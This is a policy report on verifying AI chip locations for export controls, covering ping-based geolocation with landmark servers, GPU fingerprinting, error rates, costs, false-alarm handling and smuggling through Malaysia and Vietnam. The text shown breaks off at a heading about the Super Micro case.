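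If Nvidia does measure delays, it is unclear whether it ties them to the chip's signature. The agent fetches a nonce, gathers the evidence and, in the April code, packs it with the rest of its data, which it sends once a minute by default. That delay is fine for an integrity check but too long for measuring distance, since a signal can travel 100,000 kilometers and back in one second. Nvidia could be timing other, faster messages, but unless the chip signed those too, the measurement would locate the server that replied and not necessarily the GPU.

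The coordinates may also suggest more precision than the service has. Nvidia's made-up sample record places a server in Baltimore and gives its latitude and longitude to four decimal places, which is fine enough to pick out a building, but the point is about 27 kilometers south of the city center. A regulator receiving such a record would need a margin of error, but the documented record has no field for one.

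### Identifying a chip without its key

Attestation depends on the key staying secret, and someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract a stored key. Smugglers have that access, so researchers have looked for a way to recognize a chip without relying on a stored secret.

No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and small differences can affect how they run the same program. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna, Durey and colleagues, 2022) used such differences in GPUs to tell apart computers and phones that other web-tracking methods could not distinguish. The paper presents this as a threat to privacy, but the same differences would be useful in a location check for identifying the chip.

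*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes replacing the signature with a fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run a special program on it many times, starting from a different random number each time, and store the results. A landmark server would later send the chip one of those numbers, compare its answer with the stored one and time the reply. The server would use each number only once, like a nonce.

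Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it reached, and together these numbers give the order in which the units arrived. The order varies slightly between runs on the same chip and more between chips.

Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each of 24 rented H200s for each of two starting numbers. They stored eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

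The test was small, and it was easier than real use because every chip that Tee and Happel tried to identify was already in their records, so the program only had to choose the closest of 24. A real verifier would have to pick one chip out of perhaps hundreds of thousands and also notice when a chip matched none of them. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they still need to test more chips and find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. The scheme also requires a record made before sale, so it would not help with chips already abroad unless someone could fingerprint them at a known location.

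The fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) would be less useful here because it distinguishes GPU models but not individual GPUs. It would expose a smuggler who replaced an H200 with a gaming card, but not one who replaced it with another H200.

Chip speed is a harder problem for Tee and Happel's method. Each run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, while moving a chip from Kuala Lumpur to southern China would add only about 20 milliseconds to the round trip. A smuggler could hide the move by making the program run 0.7% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed. To tell the two places apart, a verifier would need a far shorter program or one with an extremely predictable running time.

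## Estimating distance from response time

A ping limits how far away a chip can be because light in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The ping travels the distance twice, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometers between the chip and the landmark server. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* is the distance in kilometers, the limit is

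*d* ≤ 100 × *t*

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a general form of this limit, *r* = ½*ρκc*, in its tests on rented GPUs. Here *ρ* is the round-trip time, *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, and *κ* is the speed of a signal in fiber as a fraction of *c*, about two-thirds. The chip must be within a distance *r* of the landmark.

### A ceiling without a floor

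Because an operator can delay a reply but not speed it up, the formula gives a maximum distance but no minimum. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds could be in the same building as the landmark, behind a server that delays its replies.

A slow reply to a landmark in Shanghai is not evidence that the chip is outside China, since someone in Shanghai could have added the delay. Once the round trip takes 200 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 20,000 kilometers away, or halfway around the world, so the reply doesn't rule out any location on Earth.

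Alpay and Alpay conclude that enforcement needs honest landmarks close to the chips, because otherwise an operator can enlarge the circles or stop answering. AI Frontiers points out that if a chip's possible locations span most of the globe, someone may be tampering with its replies.

### Why the ceiling is usually too high

The formula treats the whole delay as travel time along a straight cable. Real cables follow coastlines, roads and railways, and traffic between neighboring countries may pass through a third. IAPS warns in a design document produced after its 2024 report that internet providers in places with less developed networks may send even domestic traffic abroad and back, and that landmarks in data centers with private backbone networks can measure extra delay.

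*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021), a paper on checking where the servers in a decentralized network are, cites effective internet speeds of between 22% and 67% of the speed of light. At the slow end, a millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 33 kilometers, a third of what the formula allows. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) found that machines answering in 30 milliseconds were 400 to 1,500 kilometers away, while the formula would have allowed 3,000.

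Congestion adds more delay when packets queue at busy routers, and many networks give ordinary pings low priority. This delay varies from moment to moment, so a landmark can avoid much of it by pinging repeatedly and keeping the fastest reply.

Signing time is harder to remove because every reply includes it. Before calculating the maximum distance, the verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, including when its owner has raised its clock speed. If the verifier subtracted the typical time instead, the calculated maximum for a chip that usually takes 4 milliseconds but sometimes takes 3 would sometimes be 100 kilometers too low. Any signing time beyond the shortest possible stays in the measurement and adds 100 kilometers per millisecond to the maximum.

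Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a security layer in high-value chips that would sign a ping and return it as quickly as possible. This layer might need new hardware, so for chips already in use, the upper limit on estimated distance depends on how fast and how consistently their current processors can sign.

Signing time also limits how much a nearby landmark can help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that location estimates are typically very imprecise but could become very precise if a landmark is very close to the device. A round trip of 0.1 milliseconds would put the chip within 10 kilometers of the landmark. But if the verifier cannot account for 1 millisecond of signing time, the upper limit on the chip's distance stays above 100 kilometers, however close the landmark is. To place a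 chip at a particular facility, a timing check would therefore need both a nearby landmark and almost perfectly predictable signing.

### From pings to a region on the map

Most proposals for locating AI chips take their procedure from research on locating ordinary computers. Much of the procedure in IAPS's design document comes from Sheng and colleagues, who developed theirs to verify the locations of participants in blockchain networks.

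The first step is choosing the landmarks. IAPS suggests renting servers from cloud providers in the countries that legally import the most AI chips, with more servers near restricted countries. The best sites have direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use. Owners also have to let the landmarks' pings through their firewalls, which typically block outside pings.

Next, the landmarks calibrate themselves by pinging one another. Their positions are known, so each landmark's delays to the others can be plotted against the actual distances. Sheng and colleagues draw a curve along the outer edge of these points. For any delay, the curve gives the greatest distance from which a machine has answered that quickly, and it never falls as the delay increases. In the 30-millisecond case, it would lower the maximum distance from 3,000 kilometers to around 1,500.

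In tests with 450 landmarks, the calibration curve limited the possible location to within 1,000 kilometers for 95% of the machines. An older method that fits a straight line to the points did so for about 85%, and using only the speed of light in fiber did so for 67%.

The calibrated ceiling is less reliable, however, because the curve is based only on past measurements from the landmarks, while the formula is based on how fast signals can travel in fiber. A chip with an unusually direct connection could respond faster than any machine at the same distance in the calibration data, and the curve would then place it too close. IAPS proposes a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed points, so roughly one point in 20 was farther away than the curve allows. That may be acceptable for deciding which chips to investigate, but the formula is safer for proving that a chip cannot be in China.

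After calibration, the landmarks ping the chip. The chip's owner would normally declare its location, so only landmarks within range of that place need to take part. Sheng and colleagues used those within 2,000 kilometers. Each landmark sends about 20 pings, though Kohls and Diaz sent 200, and keeps the fastest reply because noise can only add delay.

Each landmark then converts its fastest time into a distance and draws a circle with that radius. The chip must be where all the circles overlap. A landmark with a slow connection does no harm, since its circle is too large to exclude anything. *VerLoc* starts with the smallest circle and adds larger ones until the overlap stops shrinking.

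IAPS would repeat the whole process over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Unusually fast private links or compromised landmarks can make the method's location estimates wrong, which is one reason Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining it with a chip registry and a dense landmark network.

### Measuring one direction at a time

Halving the round-trip time assumes that the message takes equally long in each direction. If the message takes 4 milliseconds to go out by a direct cable and 10 to return by a detour, half the round trip is 7 milliseconds, even though the chip is at most 4 milliseconds' travel away.

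Abdou and van Oorschot (2018), in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet*, describe a way to estimate the shorter leg. Three trusted servers, A, B and C, synchronize their clocks and surround the place where a device is supposed to be. A sends the device a protected timestamp, which the device forwards to B and C, and the other two servers then do the same. For each pair of servers, the method keeps the faster of the two directions. Suppose the trip between A and B through the device takes 12 milliseconds, the trip between A and C takes 14, and the trip between B and C takes 16. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the delays between the device and each server, then

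*a* + *b* = 12, *a* + *c* = 14, *b* + *c* = 16

and the delays are 5, 7 and 9 milliseconds.

The servers treat these delays as lengths, without converting them into kilometers, and compare areas. If the device is inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, the three smaller triangles it forms with each pair of servers should together have about the same area as the large one. If it is outside, their total area is larger. The test shows only whether the device is inside the triangle.

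Abdou and van Oorschot report a test on 80 research computers in North America. Three acted as servers, forming a triangle, and the other 77 acted as devices. The test covered 34 such triangles, with areas equal to those of circles with radii of 100 to 400 kilometers. With 600 rounds of measurement, the method wrongly accepted 1% of the devices and wrongly rejected 2%. With 10 rounds, the error rates roughly doubled. These results exclude devices inside a triangle but close to its edge, which are the hardest to classify.

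### An example with three landmarks

Suppose an operator truthfully declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. Landmarks in Singapore, in Penang in northwestern Malaysia, and in Medan on the Indonesian island of Sumatra each ping the chip several times and keep the fastest reply. The times and calibrated distances below are invented but realistic.

| Landmark | Actual distance to the chip | Fastest reply | Ceiling from the formula | Calibrated ceiling |
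|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 310 km | 7 ms | 700 km | 450 km |
| Penang | 290 km | 5 ms | 500 km | 350 km |
| Medan | 340 km | 22 ms | 2,200 km | 1,300 km |

Medan is only slightly farther from Kuala Lumpur than Singapore is, but its reply takes three times as long because the traffic makes a detour. Medan's circle covers the entire overlap of the other two, so it does not narrow the location estimate.

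According to the formula, the chip is within 700 kilometers of Singapore and 500 kilometers of Penang. The area within both distances includes most of peninsular Malaysia, part of northern Sumatra and the southern tip of Thailand. It excludes Singapore, which is almost 600 kilometers from Penang, and ends more than 1,000 kilometers short of mainland China. The calibrated ceilings reduce this area to the middle of peninsular Malaysia and a short stretch of the Sumatran coast.

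If the chip takes 5 milliseconds longer to sign than the verifier allowed for, the maximum distances from Singapore and Penang under the formula rise to 1,200 and 1,000 kilometers. The overlap then reaches southern Myanmar, even though the chip has not moved. Myanmar is under a US arms embargo.

### What the experiments found

GPS can be accurate to between 3 and 100 meters. IAPS's 2024 report estimated that delay-based methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometers, depending largely on the algorithm. Most of the experiments fall within that range, though they measure accuracy in different ways.

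Kohls and Diaz tested *VerLoc* first in simulation and then on Nym, a privacy network of thousands of independently run servers. To learn how delay relates to distance, they took 1.8 million measurements between servers in 16 known locations and about 6,000 relays of Tor, another privacy network. In the simulation, *VerLoc* identified the right country for 92% of servers spread across 15 European countries.

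The test on Nym's real servers gave a lower median error, 60 kilometers, but a higher average, 178 kilometers, because a minority of the estimates were far off. Some of those errors may come from incorrect server locations rather than from *VerLoc*, since the servers' operators reported their own cities and the researchers had no independent way to confirm them. Using 40 reference servers instead of 80 changed the median by less than half a kilometer. Kohls and Diaz conclude that the method is suitable for checking which country a server is in, but the 92% comes from the simulation, and they give no equivalent figure for the real servers.

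These errors are the distances between a server's reported location and the single point that best fits the measured delays. *VerLoc* finds that point using typical internet speeds, which works well when the server cooperates. But someone can shift the point by adding delay. If each delay is instead used only to set a maximum distance, added delay can only enlarge the area where the server could be. The 60-kilometer median is therefore probably too optimistic for catching smugglers.

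Sheng and colleagues used a stricter measure, the farthest that a machine could be from the location its owner claimed. They tried to confirm the locations of 450 volunteer-hosted measurement devices in the United States, using first 22 and then 37 cloud servers as landmarks, and finally 450 of the measurement devices themselves. More landmarks helped, partly because they connected through more internet providers. But even with all 450, the uncertainty was within about 100 kilometers for fewer than half of the devices, and above 1,000 kilometers for 5% of them. IAPS's design document nevertheless cites this study as showing precision within about 100 kilometers, similar to *VerLoc*'s.

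Delay measurements have also exposed companies' false claims about where their servers are. In a 2018 study, Sekar, Gill and three colleagues used ping times and other network information to estimate the locations of 2,269 commercial proxy servers. The seven companies that ran them advertised locations in 222 countries and territories. About a third of the servers were definitely not in the country advertised.

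The most recent tests involve AI chips. In 2026, Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs from cloud providers and checked whether the response times were consistent with the advertised locations. They began with a server that was supposed to be in Sofia, Bulgaria, and measured response times between it and 30 landmarks around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

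Alpay and Alpay got much tighter limits when they measured response times from many more places. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 measurement devices responded. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because its response time was too short to be possible from its registered location. The closest of the others got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 kilometers of it. For an older V100, the nearest reliable device gave a limit of 298 kilometers. They attribute the difference to the density of measurement devices around each site.

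| Test | What it located | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, simulation | 1,000 simulated servers in Europe | At least 80 for nearly every server | Median error 103 km, average 122 km |
| Kohls and Diaz, real network | 943 servers in Europe | 40 or 80 per server | Median error 60 km, average 178 km |
| Sheng and colleagues | 450 devices in the US | 22 | Uncertainty under 100 km for 20%, under 1,000 km for 80% |
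| Sheng and colleagues | The same devices | 37 | Under 100 km for 25%, under 1,000 km for 85% |
| Sheng and colleagues | The same devices | 450 | Under 100 km for 45%, under 1,000 km for 95% |
| Alpay and Alpay | Rented GPU server, Sofia | 30 | Smallest circle 3,168 km |
| Alpay and Alpay | Rented V100 server | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site |
| Alpay and Alpay | Rented B200 server | 168 | Within 44 km of the declared site |

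None of these tests timed a reply that an AI chip had signed. Alpay and Alpay timed the server's network port and identified the GPU separately, from small differences in how quickly its parts read memory. They combine the two results, but this does not show that the GPU was behind the port when the reply came back. Their distance estimates also leave out the time a chip takes to sign a reply, so a check on signed replies would produce larger circles unless the verifier could subtract that time accurately.

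Avellar and Grunewald call a prototype for Nvidia's H100 "rudimentary" but successful, and Transformer reports that it used servers on Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks. Neither source gives the prototype's error in kilometers, and there is no figure for Nvidia's own software either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats triangulating a chip's position as a technical problem that still needs work.

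There is strong evidence that delays can place a cooperative server within a few hundred kilometers where landmarks are dense. It is not known how much less accurate the estimate would be for a signed reply from an AI chip in Malaysia or Thailand. A fairly cheap trial could answer this by placing a few dozen chips in known data centers, having them sign the pings, and publishing the errors.

### What a landmark network would cost

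Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The second figure comes from IAPS, and Transformer breaks it down as 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate that the work on the chips could take as little as six months. Avellar and Grunewald would leave the firmware and the landmarks to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, whose profits are large compared with these sums.

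The 2024 IAPS report was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only scheme to detect smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 per server per year, that would pay for at most ten landmarks for four years, with nothing left for firmware. Ten landmarks might be enough to cover a few high-risk countries but not the whole world. AI Frontiers reports research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy globally, and adds that a network concentrated around countries of concern could be smaller and cheaper.

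The H100 prototype suggests that renting landmarks could lower the cost further, since a landmark needs little more than a trustworthy clock, a known location and a good connection. But the estimates cover only firmware and servers. They leave out the work of opening operators' firewalls, maintaining the software, recalibrating the landmarks as networks change and investigating failed checks.

Even so, landmarks cost little compared with the chips they would monitor. The largest proposed network would cost about as much in one year as the Congressional Budget Office expects the government to spend on the committee's version of the Chip Security Act through 2031. At $25,000 each, that money would buy 500 H100s, fewer than one for every thousand H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China.

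## Placing a chip on the right side of a border

Once the landmarks have set a limit on a chip's distance, someone has to decide whether the chip passes. In its 2024 report, IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is not in a restricted country and finding out where it actually is. IAPS thinks the first capability is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that the second still has several unresolved issues.

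One fast reply from one honest landmark can prove that a chip isn't in China. In the earlier example, the Kuala Lumpur chip's 7-millisecond reply to Singapore was enough by itself, because Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from China. The slower reply to Medan allowed for a location in southern China, but the Singapore reply rules that out.

Proving that the same chip is in Malaysia takes much more precision, because the replies must rule out Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which are all far closer than China.

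### How fast the reply must be

For the narrower task, according to IAPS, a reply to one landmark is enough to show that a chip is outside restricted territory if the nearest such territory is farther from the landmark than the chip can possibly be. The chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time, so the round-trip time in milliseconds must be less than the distance to that territory in kilometers divided by 100.

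Kuala Lumpur and Hanoi are useful test cases because smugglers already move chips through Malaysia and Vietnam. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The nearest undisputed Chinese territory to Kuala Lumpur is the south coast of the island of Hainan, about 1,870 kilometers away. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could therefore rule out China with any reply faster than 18.7 milliseconds. China also holds reefs in the disputed Spratly Islands, about 1,400 kilometers away, and counting them would lower the limit to 14 milliseconds. A smuggled cluster is unlikely to be on those reefs, and a working connection within the city should easily beat either limit.

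Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so the limit there is 1.4 milliseconds. That has to cover the trip across the city, any queues at routers, and any of the chip's signing time that the verifier cannot safely subtract. One millisecond of signing time left in the measurement would use up 100 of the 140 kilometers.

The table applies the same calculation to other places, assuming a landmark next to the chip. The distances are approximate and measured in a straight line to the nearest land.

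| Chip's location | Territory to rule out | Distance | Longest round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | China | 1,870 km | 18.7 ms |
| Tokyo | China | 1,080 km | 10.8 ms |
| Seoul | China | 350 km | 3.5 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Singapore | 290 km | 2.9 ms |
| Taipei | China | 170 km | 1.7 ms |
| Hanoi | China | 140 km | 1.4 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Indonesia | 110 km | 1.1 ms |
| Seoul | North Korea | 40 km | 0.4 ms |
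| Kinmen, at its closest point | China | 2 km | 0.02 ms |
| Johor Bahru | Singapore | 1 km | 0.01 ms |

By this measure, proving that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is in Malaysia is slightly harder than proving that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, because the Indonesian island of Rupat is so close to Kuala Lumpur. Proving that a chip is in Malaysia is practically impossible in Johor Bahru, at the southern end of the peninsula, because the causeway to Singapore is about a kilometer long and a signal can cross it and return in a hundredth of a millisecond.

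The triangle test, which Abdou and van Oorschot (2019) also summarize, doesn't solve this. Peninsular Malaysia has the same area as a circle with a radius of about 200 kilometers, so only the smaller of their test triangles would fit inside it. Johor Bahru would be at the edge, where the test works worst.

Moving the landmark farther from the border does not help either. The time limit rises, but the signal takes longer to reach the chip, and this added travel time is always at least as large as the increase in the limit. The time left for detours, queues and signing is therefore never more than the chip's distance from the border divided by 100. Using more landmarks does not change this, because at least one of them must exclude the border point nearest the chip.

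A badly placed landmark can waste most of that time. In one of IAPS's examples, data centers in Tokyo and Osaka exchange pings in about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts a Tokyo chip within 933 kilometers of Osaka. IAPS correctly concludes that the chip is not plausibly in China, but the margin is small, because the eastern tip of China's Jilin province is about 960 kilometers from Osaka. If signing added a third of a millisecond, a lawful chip in central Tokyo would fail the check. A landmark in Tokyo would leave almost 11 milliseconds to spare.

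Distances between cities can also be misleading. IAPS lists Seoul and the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 kilometers apart, as an example of population centers near a border. But a smuggler can put a server on the nearest Chinese land, around Dandong at the mouth of the Yalu River, which is only about 350 kilometers from Seoul.

### Sites too close for a ping

Showing that a chip is in Hanoi rather than China is difficult but perhaps possible. Alpay and Alpay got a reply from a rented B200 server in 0.79 milliseconds, which would have been fast enough and left about 0.6 milliseconds for signing. Their 298-kilometer limit for the V100 server would have been too loose. Ho Chi Minh City is some 870 kilometers from Hainan, which allows almost 9 milliseconds, so a ping could fairly easily show that chips in southern Vietnam are outside China.

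Closer to the border, a ping can't show which side a chip is on. A data center in Lang Son, a Vietnamese city about 15 kilometers from China, would have to respond within 0.15 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China. The limit would be even tighter on Taiwan's outlying islands of Kinmen, which is 2 kilometers from Chinese-held land at its closest point, and Matsu, which is roughly 10 kilometers from the mainland.

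Timing can hardly ever rule out North Korea for a chip in Seoul. North Korea is under a US arms embargo, so Huizenga's proposed June amendment to the defense bill would make it a destination of concern. IAPS argues in its Japanese example that North Korea's connections to the global internet are so poor that a chip there would be very unlikely to answer Osaka so quickly, and that the route and internet address would look odd. That is a reasonable ground for clearing chips in Seoul, but unlike the distance limit, which relies only on physics, it relies on judgment about North Korea's network.

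If a regulator relaxed the limit to 3.5 milliseconds near borders, far more chips in Hanoi would pass, but so could a chip in Nanning, the capital of China's Guangxi region, about 330 kilometers away.

The calibrated curve from the previous section relaxes the limit less obviously. It assumes that traffic travels at ordinary internet speeds, but a smuggler can lease a faster private fiber line, known as dark fiber. Suppose the curve allows 50 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time. A chip in the Chinese city of Chongzuo, about 215 kilometers from Hanoi, could reply in as little as 2.2 milliseconds over a very direct line, and the curve would then place it within 110 kilometers of Hanoi, inside Vietnam. IAPS's price estimates put such a line at about $13,000 to $200,000 a month, which is small compared with $25 million for a thousand H100s at $25,000 each.

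A smuggler might even use a radio or laser link, since light travels about 50% faster through air than through fiber. IAPS suggests using the speed of light in a vacuum if that becomes a serious concern. Hanoi's limit would then fall to about 0.9 milliseconds and Kuala Lumpur's to about 12.5 milliseconds. But after a moderate amount of experimenting with real ping times, IAPS found that lawful chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time. The speed of light in fiber is therefore the better default, and the stricter test can be kept for sites where investigators suspect a special link.

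For sites that fail because of their position, IAPS and others suggest three remedies.

One option is to add landmarks. IAPS's design document calls for particularly dense coverage near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. Its 2024 report suggested one landmark per metropolitan area in East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, but only several in each region far from restricted countries, such as South America. In Hanoi, a landmark connected directly to the data center's internet provider could eliminate most of the detour. It would also show that the chip was in or near Hanoi, which is much more than Commerce needs to know, so operators near borders would give up more privacy than operators in São Paulo. Adding landmarks cannot make the check work in Kinmen, however close they are.

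Authenticated satellite signals are far more precise. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, can add digital signatures to its messages so that receivers can detect forgeries. IAPS's design document suggests using it for data centers near borders, whose operators would have to install antennas. IAPS's earlier report warned that someone might still fool receivers by recording and replaying satellite signals, even encrypted ones. A smuggler could also leave the antenna in Lang Son and run a cable across the border to the chip, so the verifier would still need to establish that the antenna and chip were in the same building.

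Site visits are the most dependable remedy near a border. Under the June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, Commerce could require pings in Kuala Lumpur and audits in Lang Son. Inspectors are scarce, but pings can clear most other sites and free inspectors for places like Lang Son. CSET's preferred approach, in which inspectors follow up leads from pings, would not work there because a ping would flag every chip, whether or not anyone had moved it, so audits would have to be routine.

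### False alarms in a fleet of a million chips

If one million exported chips must each pass a location check once a day, and a lawful chip fails on 0.1% of days because of congestion, a broken cable or a software fault, there would be 1,000 false flags a day, or 365,000 a year. The ten or so extra employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would each have about 100 to investigate every day, on top of their other work. A 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 false flags a day, and a 0.01% rate would produce 100.

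Nvidia's current system, Fleet Intelligence, is smaller, covering more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export Controls* (2026). A daily false-flag rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 false flags a day.

The share of flags that are real would depend on how much smuggling there is. If smugglers took 50,000 of the million chips over a year, about 140 would disappear each day, and only one new flag in eight would be real. Investigators would need some way to tell the real flags from the false ones.

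Repeating the check makes a lawful chip less likely to fail. Signals over an ordinary connection can't travel faster than light in fiber, so one fast reply is enough to show that a chip is close by, even if other replies are slow. The verifier can therefore ping a chip many times a day and pass it if any reply is fast enough, without giving a chip in China a chance to pass. This doesn't hold with the calibrated curve, because each extra attempt is another chance for an unusually fast reply to clear a chip wrongly.

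Repeat checks also help separate brief faults from missing chips, though less than they would if failures on different days were independent. In that case, the chance of a lawful chip failing two days running would be 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million, and only one lawful chip in the whole fleet would do so on a typical day. But all the chips in a data center usually share a network path, so if a firewall update blocks the landmark on Monday, it will probably still block it on Tuesday, and for every chip in the building.

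The table below shows the same fleet under two assumptions. The last column assumes that a chip that fails one day has a 90% chance of failing the next.

| Failed days in a row | Lawful chips flagged, independent failures | Lawful chips flagged, persistent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 900 |
| 7 | Practically none | About 530 |
| 30 | Practically none | About 47 |

The 90% figure is invented, but with any figure close to it, a second day of checks hardly reduces the false alarms. Repeating the check also doesn't help a chip whose traffic always takes a detour. A lawful chip in Hanoi that never answers in less than 3 milliseconds will fail every day.

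The shared path makes investigation easier, though. Suppose the million chips are in 100 data centers, with 10,000 chips in each, and all the chips in a building fail together. Then the average of 1,000 flags a day comes from only three or four outages a year, each lasting about ten days. The operator could explain 10,000 flags in one call. IAPS's 2024 report similarly predicts that regulators will monitor groups of chips with something in common, such as the same end user or shipping company.

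Partial failures deserve the most attention. If 500 chips stop responding while the other 9,500 in the building still respond over the same connection, the network probably isn't the cause. Someone may have removed the 500 chips, or a fault may have affected only their part of the building. A smuggler could hide a removal by disconnecting the whole building, so a complete outage cannot be excused indefinitely.

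Repeat checks would be more informative if they included a landmark on another internet provider's network, which can be used to check whether only one route has failed. IAPS's design document also suggests tracing the packets' route, comparing the chip's internet address with databases, and asking the internet provider about its network.

The blog post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes correcting for congestion instead, using the time a cryptographic handshake takes. But an operator can slow down its own handshake. If the verifier subtracted that delay as congestion, a chip in China could appear closer than it was, so a verifier should subtract only delays that the operator cannot inflate.

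Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* objects that legitimate companies would spend time and money reporting false positives while smugglers found ways around the system. The calculation supports part of this, since a company with chips in Hanoi could face constant failures without doing anything wrong. But in places like Kuala Lumpur, where a lawful chip has more than ten times as long to answer, most false positives would come from outages, which companies could report by site.

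Automatic penalties are harder to defend. IAPS has discussed having chips slow down or stop working after failed checks, though in its design document it proposes waiting until thorough testing has validated the system. In the example of 100 data centers, such a feature could shut down lawful ones three or four times a year.

### Slow replies, silence and chips without power

A slow reply means only that its timing cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted country. IAPS gives the example of a chip smuggled from Japan to Shanghai, whose reply takes about 24 milliseconds one way to reach a landmark in Osaka. That time places the chip within 4,848 kilometers of Osaka, an area that includes China and many other places. IAPS would investigate such a chip further, and it recommends a fixed limit above which the verifier should not claim to have ruled out a restricted country.

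A slow ping alone is poor evidence that a chip is far away, because internet routes can be roundabout. IAPS found that pings between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than pings between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

A change in a chip's usual reply time is more informative. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur has replied in 3 milliseconds for a year and now takes 40, someone may have moved it. Or the data center may have changed its internet provider, in which case its other chips should have slowed down at the same time. The verifier should ping the chip again from other landmarks and ask the operator for an explanation if none of them gets a fast reply.

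A chip may fail to reply for several reasons. It may be a spare, in a repair shop, or in transit to another data center. It may be in an air-gapped facility, which is deliberately cut off from the internet. It may also be running in Shenzhen with the landmark's address blocked. These cases look identical from the outside, because a chip cannot sign a reply if it has no power or never receives the message.

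IAPS's design document accounts for legitimate absences by requiring owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. An operator could declare in advance that 200 chips would be offline for a month, and the verifier would then treat undeclared absences more seriously. The declaration needs an end date, and someone should occasionally check the serial numbers of chips in storage, because smugglers could otherwise easily claim that missing chips are there. For air-gapped data centers, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points to the bill's option of periodic audits.

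If a chip doesn't respond to a location check and its owner hasn't declared an outage, the consequences should be at least as serious as for a slow reply. Otherwise, a smuggler whose chip would reply suspiciously slowly could avoid the consequences by unplugging the network cable.

The June amendment gives the operator a "reasonable time" to fix the problem before a report is due but doesn't specify a number of days, so the deadline depends on Commerce's final rule.

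In the persistent-failure example, almost half of the honest outages would still end in a report if the grace period were a week. With 30 days, only about 4% would, but a shell company would have a month to ship the chips to China and disappear. One compromise is to allow a few weeks when all of a data center's chips stop responding, provided that the operator answers questions promptly, but only a few days when some chips stop and the rest keep responding. The amendment does not forbid this distinction. The verifier can keep pinging the chips throughout the grace period, so only the formal report to BIS need be delayed.

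## Which diversions a country-level check catches and misses

A country-level check works well against the simplest kind of smuggling, in which someone ships chips to China and runs them there. It is much weaker when the chips sit unpowered in a warehouse. It can't detect cases where the chips stay in a permitted country but a Chinese company owns or rents them.

### Re-export through Southeast Asia

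Diverted chips usually reach China through a company in a country such as Malaysia or Vietnam that imports them legally and ships them on. A chip running in Shenzhen is too far from Kuala Lumpur to answer a landmark there within 18.7 milliseconds, the maximum response time that rules out China. A late reply or no reply is a reason to investigate. A more precise check would add little evidence of the violation, but an address would help investigators find the buyer.

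A shell company may ship servers on without ever plugging them in, so no landmark would have earlier fast replies to compare with the later silence. To detect this, whoever runs the check would need the chips' identities from the seller and a date by which each chip must first reply. Without the deadline, the company could say indefinitely that its servers were still in their boxes.

Pings are especially useful against small shipments because a landmark can ping every chip at a site. The 50 re-exports that C4ADS traced were worth about $270,000 on average, enough for roughly ten H100s at $25,000 apiece. If ten chips were missing from a site that should have 1,000, an inspector who checked 50 serial numbers at random would miss the loss about 60% of the time.

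C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came through uncredentialed companies as part of contracts worth millions. C4ADS identified the buyers from Chinese government records, whereas a ping could have shown only that the chips were not where they should have been.

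The billing country in a sales record can differ from the country where the chips were delivered. Burke and Benson, in a timeline of chip controls for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus, cite Nvidia's statement that it billed 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing. A country-level check therefore needs each chip's delivery address, since comparing its location with the billing address would flag many lawful sales.

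### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

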